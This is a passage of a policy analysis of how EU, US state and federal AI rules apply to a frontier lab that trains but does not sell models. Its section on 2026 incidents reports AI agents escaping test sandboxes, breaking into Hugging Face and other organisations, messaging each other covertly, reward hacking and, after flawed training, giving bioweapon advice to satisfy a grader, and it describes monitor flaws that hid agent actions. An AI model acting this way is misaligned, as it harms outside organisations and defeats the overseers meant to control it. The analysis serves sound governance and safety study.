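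All these powers concern providers, and a lab becomes a provider of a model only by placing it on the market. The Commission can designate a model and fine its developer for failing to notify, but only if the model is within the Act's scope. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model, if they know it exists. If the test lab replied that it was not a provider, the Commission would first have to show that someone had supplied or used the model in the EU, and the best evidence of in-house use would be in the lab's own access logs.

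## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law with duties specifically for models that a company uses in-house. These duties apply even if the developer never sells or releases the model, but only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A lab that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has no sales is therefore exempt from them.

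California's SB 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois then adopted most of its definitions, so its wording matters in all three states.

### Who is a developer, and what counts as deployment

Three definitions in SB 53 decide most of the test lab's position. They appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law as enacted:

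- A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run.
- A *large frontier developer* is one that also passes the $500 million revenue test, which counts affiliates' revenue and looks at the preceding calendar year.
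- To *deploy* a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access that a developer grants mainly so that someone can help develop or evaluate the model doesn't count.

The test lab became a frontier developer when it started its training run, because the definition includes a developer that "intends to use" enough computing power. Under EU law, by contrast, a lab becomes the provider of a model only by placing the model on the market.

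Under the definition of deployment, a private preview's main purpose helps determine whether it counts. SSI would not have deployed a model by giving an investor early access so that he could evaluate it, but it would have if he mainly used the model for his own work. A regulator would have to work out the main purpose, probably from what SSI and the investor said about it.

An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. Nvidia's revenue is far above the threshold, but buying shares in SSI doesn't make it an affiliate unless it also gains control. If Meta had succeeded in buying SSI in 2025, SSI would have had an affiliate with more than enough revenue. California could then have required a full set of safety documents from SSI, even if its researchers and models had stayed the same.

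The revenue test also takes effect with a delay, so a lab that makes its first sale in January 2027 and earns $3 billion that year becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028. SB 53 doesn't define gross revenue, so interest on unspent investment might count. That would probably make no difference, because even $8 billion at 4% interest earns only $320 million a year.

### What every frontier developer owes

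SB 53 imposes four duties on every frontier developer, regardless of revenue. Three already apply to the test lab, and the fourth would apply at the lab's first release.

It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

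- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

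Deception is the most relevant kind of incident for a lab without products, because the lab must report it even if nobody has been hurt. If the test lab's coding agent switched off its activity logs and hid this from the researchers, the lab might well have to report it to the state. But the lab's own staff would first decide whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If thieves copied the weights but nobody was killed or injured, the test lab would probably not have to report the theft. This is a serious omission because a stolen model can cause harm months later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill from July 2026, counts theft of weights and loss of control as incidents even if nobody is killed or injured.

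SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The ban does little about a lab that stays silent. If SSI has trained a large enough model, its promise to keep safety "ahead" might count as a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. But without a definition of "ahead", the promise would be hard to prove false.

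The whistleblower rules are much stronger. They protect employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if they have evidence that the lab has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The danger doesn't have to involve a breach of the law, so employees can report it even at a lab with few legal duties.

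An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to a dismissal, the lab must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can block the dismissal while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order.

Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a critique of the bill, warns that these court orders could become a "layoff shield", because an employee facing dismissal could file a weak claim and delay the decision for months. The law partly addresses this by letting a developer discipline or dismiss someone for conduct unrelated to the claim. The remaining risk is a real burden on employers, but employees may be the only people who can warn the state about a lab that publishes nothing.

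SB 53's whistleblower protections may cover few people. A researcher who trains models but has no responsibility for risk might not qualify, and legislators removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53, but it gives less help to someone who thinks the lab is behaving dangerously without breaking the law.

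The remaining duty, to publish a transparency report, begins when a developer releases a model. A developer below the revenue threshold has to report only basic facts: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Only large developers have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The test lab could therefore release its first model publicly and comply with SB 53 without saying whether it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

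### What only large developers owe

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors, and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The company must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

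California would learn something from these documents about a lab that releases nothing, though perhaps not much. Kwon and Casper point out that the state receives summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to check them. A company also has to summarise only the assessments it has made, so one whose framework called for a single assessment a year might have nothing new to summarise in the other three quarters.

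This table shows the result for the test lab.

| Duty under SB 53 | Does it apply to the test lab? | How SB 53 enforces it against the test lab |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | No fine |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | No fine |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Employees can sue |
| Publish a transparency report | Only at its first release, and without risk assessments | No fine |
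| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | – |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | No | – |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel for staff | No | – |

SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from OpenAI if it fails to report an incident, but the law provides no penalty if the test lab fails to report the same incident. An employee who told the Attorney General about the lab's failure would still have legal protection.

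Suppose a rival had trained the same model and used it in-house in the same way, but also sold access and earned $600 million last year. SB 53 would require the rival to give California a framework and regular summaries, but it requires neither from the test lab. Customers, journalists and competitors would also examine the rival's products, while the test lab has no such outside observers. The law therefore requires the most information about internal use from companies that outsiders can already observe.

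### How the revenue test reached $500 million

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047. In early September 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to raise its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and to require safety frameworks only from large developers.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, attributes the changes to "opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two technology industry groups, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it. It is unclear which of these groups, if any, asked for the $500 million figure. Anthropic supported the bill.

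The higher figure made no difference to the test lab, which has no revenue and would have been below $100 million too. It matters more for a start-up with early sales of, say, $200 million a year. Three other amendments mattered more for labs without products:

- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. With that power, the state might have been able to include a lab like the test lab without passing another law.
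- Developers no longer had to publish their risk assessments of models used internally. They would send confidential summaries to the state instead.
- Independent audits, due to begin in 2030, disappeared from the bill.

The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The argument for the revenue test is about the cost of compliance. The Legislature said in the law's findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Out of Control accepts the practical case for this, since a law with high fixed costs can protect large companies from new competitors.

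*Out of Control* calls the revenue exemption inconsistent with the bill's purpose: "A 10^26‑FLOP model doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it." It also objects that the test counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. About 9,100 US companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, among them banks, hospital systems and retailers. If one of them trained a frontier model, it would owe the full set of duties, while a specialist AI lab with no sales would not. The paper concedes that such companies will almost always license a model rather than train one.

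Out of Control argues that the bill's costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size, and it does not ask California to regulate small labs more strictly. Still, its objection about consistency is right, and the law's supporters have more reason to worry about it than opponents do, because it is the supporters who believe these models could cause a catastrophe.

The concern about cost is reasonable for a start-up with little money but much weaker for a lab that can spend $280 million on one training run. A staff of 50 would have to spend some time writing a framework and a few summaries a year, but Magic published a policy when it was about two years old. In the law's findings, the Legislature also treats small companies as if they were behind the frontier, even though a straight-shot lab could have low revenue and a leading model. The Legislature partly acknowledged this problem in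 another finding, that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

### New York drops its spending test

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The test lab would have qualified with its single run, at an estimated cost of $280 million.

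The spending test never took effect. Loring (2026) reports in *New York's RAISE Act* that Governor Kathy Hochul and legislative leaders agreed to replace it when she signed the Act on 19 December 2025. Andrews writes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the replacement is a $500 million revenue test identical to California's. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

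According to Mondaq, the Act would cover the country's largest AI developers under either definition. That is true of companies like OpenAI and Google, which spend and earn a great deal. But New York's change of definition matters for a lab that spends as much as a large developer and earns nothing, because the original test would have covered it and the new one doesn't.

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish a framework and to send summaries of risks from internal use to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must also register with that office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years. Privately held developers must name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. Requiring a secretive lab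 to register would be useful, but the requirement covers only developers above the revenue threshold.

New York's RAISE Act requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. As in California, the fine for failing to report applies only to large developers. Kwon and Casper add that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, so the test lab's employees would lack the protection that is easiest to enforce against the lab in California.

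The RAISE Act also applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A Californian lab that sells a chatbot nationwide meets this condition almost automatically. The test lab would meet it only if it trained or ran its models in New York, for example from an office in Manhattan.

New York, unlike California, gives a new office the power to make rules to implement its Act. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency, and the text doesn't limit these requirements to large developers. A determined regulator might use this power to ask all frontier developers about internal use, although a lab without revenue could object that the office was bringing back duties the Legislature had chosen not to place on the lab.

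### Illinois adds annual audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the law's main addition to the other two is a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The table compares the three laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
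|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage test for internal-use duties | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | The same |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | The same, but the state must agree to another schedule | The same as New York |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
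| Maximum penalty, for large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets no later start date for the summaries of risks from internal use, so they appear to be due from 2027, a year before the framework. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents, can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result, and must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

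An annual audit suits a lab without products because it doesn't depend on a launch. It would also address Kwon and Casper's complaint that nobody checks the summaries, since an auditor could compare what a company told the state about its internal models with the company's own records. But the requirement covers only large frontier developers, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The test lab won't qualify until it has revenue, so the requirement doesn't apply to it yet.

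Even this law seems to have been written with product companies in mind. A developer must keep the unredacted audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". If a company above the revenue threshold never released the model, it would be unclear when the five years began.

The test lab would still have to report incidents and protect whistleblowers if Illinois law applied to it, because those duties cover every frontier developer. Illinois also changed its general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation against any employee who reports a violation of the new law in good faith, whether or not the employee works on risk.

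The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will deploy and operate their models in those states and across the country. This reasoning holds only for companies that operate so widely, since a lab that uses its models in a single building can locate that building in another state.

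### A federal bill with no revenue test

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill that would cover the test lab much more directly. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) has no revenue threshold. It would cover anyone who develops a system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" that is trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developing includes taking steps to start a training run.

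A covered developer would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over information that could include its code, training data and model weights. It could not deploy a system outside the company unless it had met these duties.

Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill's enforcement depends on external release, because the ban on deployment can't affect a system that never leaves its developer. But the bill would also fine developers at least $1 million a day for failing to take part in the programme or provide information, whether or not they release anything. If the test lab refused for a year, it would owe at least $365 million, more than the estimated cost of its training run.

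Their other objection, that the government may not know whom to ask, is stronger. SSI is publicly known, so the department could write to it, but the department wouldn't know whether SSI had trained a system using more than 10^26 operations. If SSI said it hadn't, the department would need evidence from an employee or a chip supplier to challenge the answer. The bill would require the department to propose ways to monitor the use of AI hardware and cloud computing, which could eventually help it detect such training.

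A lab could also argue that a model it uses only for its own research is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Kwon and Casper think such research would arguably be covered. This argument would be weaker if the lab planned to sell the results one day, as SSI presumably does with its "one product".

### California's first review of its definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether the Legislature should update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This gives the state a yearly chance to reconsider the revenue test.

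Under SB 53, the purpose of the definition of "large frontier developer" is to cover "well-resourced frontier developers", but the definition relies on revenue, which is a poor measure of resources. SSI has raised about $8 billion, which makes it well-resourced by any ordinary standard. If it has trained a frontier model, the current definition still treats it like a start-up with little funding.

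The department must also consider whether a developer can tell before training that a definition will cover it, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The revenue test is simple, but outsiders often can't check a private company's revenue. They can't measure its funding exactly either. Press estimates of SSI's total funding differ by up to $1 billion, though all are many times higher than $500 million.

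The department can only make recommendations, so any change to the revenue test would need a new law. New York's office must include any recommended updates to the RAISE Act in its annual reports from January 2028, and the Illinois agency must do the same for SB 315 from January 2029.

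## Incidents during testing and training in 2026, and the commitments that followed

In 2026, AI models got into the computer systems of several outside organisations while their developers were testing them. METR had warned about this kind of harm in January 2025. In response to the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training and made promises about how they would train models. Many of those promises apply long before a release, so a lab without products could make them too.

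### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

The most serious of these breaches took place between 11 and 13 July at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' full hacking ability, so it had switched off some safeguards. The models worked as agents in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Some got online anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them with the test, and broke in.

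OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research prototype that only a few of its staff used and it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for less of it. The agents gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also misused accounts or applications belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI found no effect on its own products or customer data, so rules that protect only a developer's customers would not have covered this harm.

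Hugging Face discovered the breach and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI's staff linked the breach to their own company on 20 July, while investigating an alert about other activity on their network. OpenAI announced the link on 21 July, eight days after the breach ended.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on earlier signs. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service, and some got internet access they weren't supposed to have. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents taking the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents overloaded the shared service in early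 July. OpenAI took it offline, added restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July.

The behaviour had developed during training. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the prototype and found that the model probed systems outside its task more often as the run went on. Training sometimes rewarded this, which would have made the model more likely to try again. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

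### Anthropic's three breaches and a training run in September

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an error in an outside evaluator's setup had given the models internet access, so they did not need to escape the test environment. Their instructions described the environment as simulated, and Anthropic suspects that the models explained away evidence that it was real.

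The breaches affected three organisations and dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident from its own testing, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

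On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The incident caused no known damage to outsiders. It happened during training, before a company would normally test a finished model.

| Incident | Stage of the model | Harm to outsiders | Who discovered it | Time until public disclosure |
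|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Mainly a research prototype under test | Access to live systems, private code and data | Hugging Face; OpenAI then identified its own models as the cause | 8 days from the end of the breach |
| Anthropic, from April | Two named models and an internal one, under test without cyber safeguards | Unauthorised access at three organisations | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Three months or more for the earliest |
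| OpenAI, 20 September | A model in training | None known | OpenAI | About 5 days |

Some of these models were already on sale in a safer form, but customers' access played no part in the harm. A lab that never sold anything could run the same tests and cause the same breaches.

### What the developers promised about training

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype, and of models derived from it, on 25 July. In August, it acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had done smaller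 runs, checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. It started that run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the delay.

The two-week pause covered models intended for deployment, so it would have had little effect on a straight-shot lab, which has none. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face wasn't intended for deployment either, though OpenAI had already shut it down separately.

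The wording in September was much broader. OpenAI paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, whether or not it planned to release them. The Press Trust of India tied the pause to the incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press tied it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. It isn't clear when training resumed, but OpenAI had released two GPT-6.2 models by about 19 November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

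OpenAI's plans for everyday training may matter more than these pauses. In its technical report on the July breach, it promised to test alignment throughout a model's lifecycle, including for models used only by its staff or used to teach other models. It also promised to set thresholds for intervening during reinforcement learning, based on how serious the misbehaviour was. It extended a system in which an AI monitor reviews a model's written reasoning and actions and alerts staff to signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards.

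OpenAI's procedure for serious alerts is specific enough to test. The monitor pages staff at any hour, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But an alert alone isn't enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

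In September OpenAI also published a paper on safety cases for frontier training. In a safety case for training, unlike one for a release, the lab has to argue that the run itself is acceptably safe before anyone knows exactly what the model will be able to do. This kind is more useful for a lab without products, but it may do little to restrain the lab's managers if they both write the argument and accept it. OpenAI has since agreed to show some of its safety-case documents to an outside assessor.

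Anthropic paused its external cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Each environment is a set of tasks that a model practises, together with the program that scores it. Anthropic built a monitor to block attempts to escape and then resumed most of the training. By 31 August, some environments still needed a human review or a better monitor.

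Anthropic had also interrupted training before any of this became public. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the task properly). In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in over 10% of the environments, but its reviewers sometimes dismissed real ones as false alarms.

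To find out how much such problems matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. The attacks were simulated, and a mix of 80 flawed environments is worse than ordinary training, but the result suggests that a company can create or prevent such dangers during training, whether or not it ever sells the model.

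### Embedded evaluators in practice

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. He did so as part of wider proposals on the pace of AI development. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access".

OpenAI had already let outsiders examine its monitoring system. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to do so between 21 July and 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary, in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the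 summary, and the evaluators could not say independently where it had done so. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its products' safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

The two nonprofits also analysed the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. Most of the early warnings fell outside those dates.

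Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that on 22 September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which include giving a company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
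|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after pretraining | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
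| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

The four assessors will concentrate on training and internal use, so this kind of scrutiny doesn't depend on a release. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This improves on the summer pilot because readers will at least know what an assessor couldn't examine. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable.

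Under these terms, the assessors still have much less access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve members of the assessors' teams.

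OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can use a procedure to get OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An evaluator with real employee-level access could check whether staff paused an experiment within 30 minutes of an alert.

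A lab without products could easily copy these terms and still tell the public very little, because Transluce's agreement keeps results about internal-only models private and all of the lab's models would be internal-only. The arrangement would also be a greater burden on a small lab. Apollo's six people are a tiny share of OpenAI's staff but would equal about 12% of a staff of 50. Companies already worry that evaluators will take secrets to rivals, and SSI would probably worry more than most because it has hardly any assets apart from its research and staff.

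### A measure of pretraining progress, and limits on capability

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the measure the company uses to track pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should share it and eventually use it to set limits on development.

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. To measure how well it predicts, a developer runs it on text that it did not see in training and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

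L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^L.

L is the log-perplexity that OpenAI published. A lower score means better predictions. If a model could always narrow the next token down to ten equally likely candidates, its perplexity would be ten. The last column of the table assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
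| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

Pachocki can't say what those further abilities will be. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and to have people try to break their safety cases, by the time anyone first *uses* the models. He also proposes a shared limit that no developer would cross until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, with a second limit to follow. He thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce improvements in pretraining too quickly for safety research to keep up.

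Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in the post *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

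For a straight-shot lab, a perplexity limit has two advantages over most existing rules. A lab can measure perplexity as soon as it has a partly trained model, so the limit can apply even if the lab has released nothing and has no revenue. The limit could also cover a lab that trains efficiently enough to stay below the compute thresholds, because its model's perplexity might still be low enough to cross the limit.

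Perplexity misses a great deal, however. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training and models that reason at length before answering. A limit on perplexity alone would have treated the two models as roughly equal.

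Scores from different labs are also hard to compare, because they depend on how each developer divides text into tokens and on the test text, which in OpenAI's case is its own internal code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, doesn't consider labs' scores directly comparable. HeadTopics's *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開...* gives a score of 0.819 for a Microsoft model on the test data OpenAI used. If that is correct, OpenAI must have shared the data or run the test itself, and other labs could agree to do something similar.

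SSI would be a difficult case even with shared data. If, as rumoured, its model keeps learning as it reads, the model's score would depend on what it had read just before the test. Unless an outsider ran the test, SSI would also be reporting its own score, if it reported one.

### Whether a lab without products would do the same

These episodes weaken the claim that duties on training are impractical. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their most important training, looked for problems, fixed some of them and continued. OpenAI found its September pause costly, but it released new models within two months.

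But both companies were under heavy public scrutiny. Hugging Face had already disclosed the July breach when OpenAI discovered its own part in it. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's Attorney General cited the breach as one of 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI also presented its embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Anthropic's freeze in April is the best evidence that a company will interrupt training without such pressure, but outsiders could not tell whether SSI had ever done the same.

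If the test lab's agents broke into another company's systems, the victim might discover the breach without learning who was responsible. The lab couldn't count on remaining unidentified, since Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. But SB 53 might not require the lab to report a breach that injured nobody, unless the agents had also deceived the lab's staff.

The companies also made most of these promises voluntarily and can withdraw most of them. OpenAI decided for itself in August that it had enough evidence to start its largest run, and it never specified how much would be too little. It also greatly narrowed its promise of employee-like access in about two months, while journalists and former employees were watching. A lab with less public attention could abandon a similar promise more quietly.

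A small research lab is arguably unlikely to have an incident like the one at Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages during that incident and about 700 joined the attack. A lab with 50 employees may run far fewer agents, and rare behaviour is less likely to appear in fewer runs. If a model did something dangerous in one run out of 10,000, a lab that ran it 1,000 times would have about a 10% chance of seeing it happen, and one that ran it 50,000 times would have a chance above 99%.

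But the objection is only partly right, because a single agent caused the September incident and Anthropic's breaches didn't depend on many agents working together. Reinforcement learning also requires a model to attempt tasks over and over, so a lab with very few employees can still run a great many agents. SSI should be able to run many more once it has the chips from its Nvidia deal, but it would still have only a few dozen people to respond when a monitor raised an alarm overnight.

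## Rules and proposals triggered by training or spending

The promises that OpenAI and Anthropic made about training in 2026 were voluntary, but governments had already imposed or proposed compulsory duties at that stage. The US government required reports on large training runs from early 2024 until President Trump revoked the requirement in January 2025. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with duties that began before a training run did, but the governor vetoed it. Both the requirement and the bill would have applied to the test lab.

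### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), he directed the Commerce Department to require information from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" powerful general-purpose models. Until the department set its own thresholds, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

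Companies had to report three things on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, including tests for help with biological weapons, discovery of software vulnerabilities and self-replication, along with any safeguards they had added.

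None of this depended on a release or on revenue. The test lab would have had to submit its first report while it was still planning its training run.

The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second to report its location and computing power. An H100 is rated at roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so the threshold was about 100,000 chips. The test lab would need about 64,000 to finish its run in 90 days, so it could have stayed below the threshold. But if the lab rented those chips at a site above the threshold, the site's owner would have had to report it, giving the department a second source of information about where such a run could take place.

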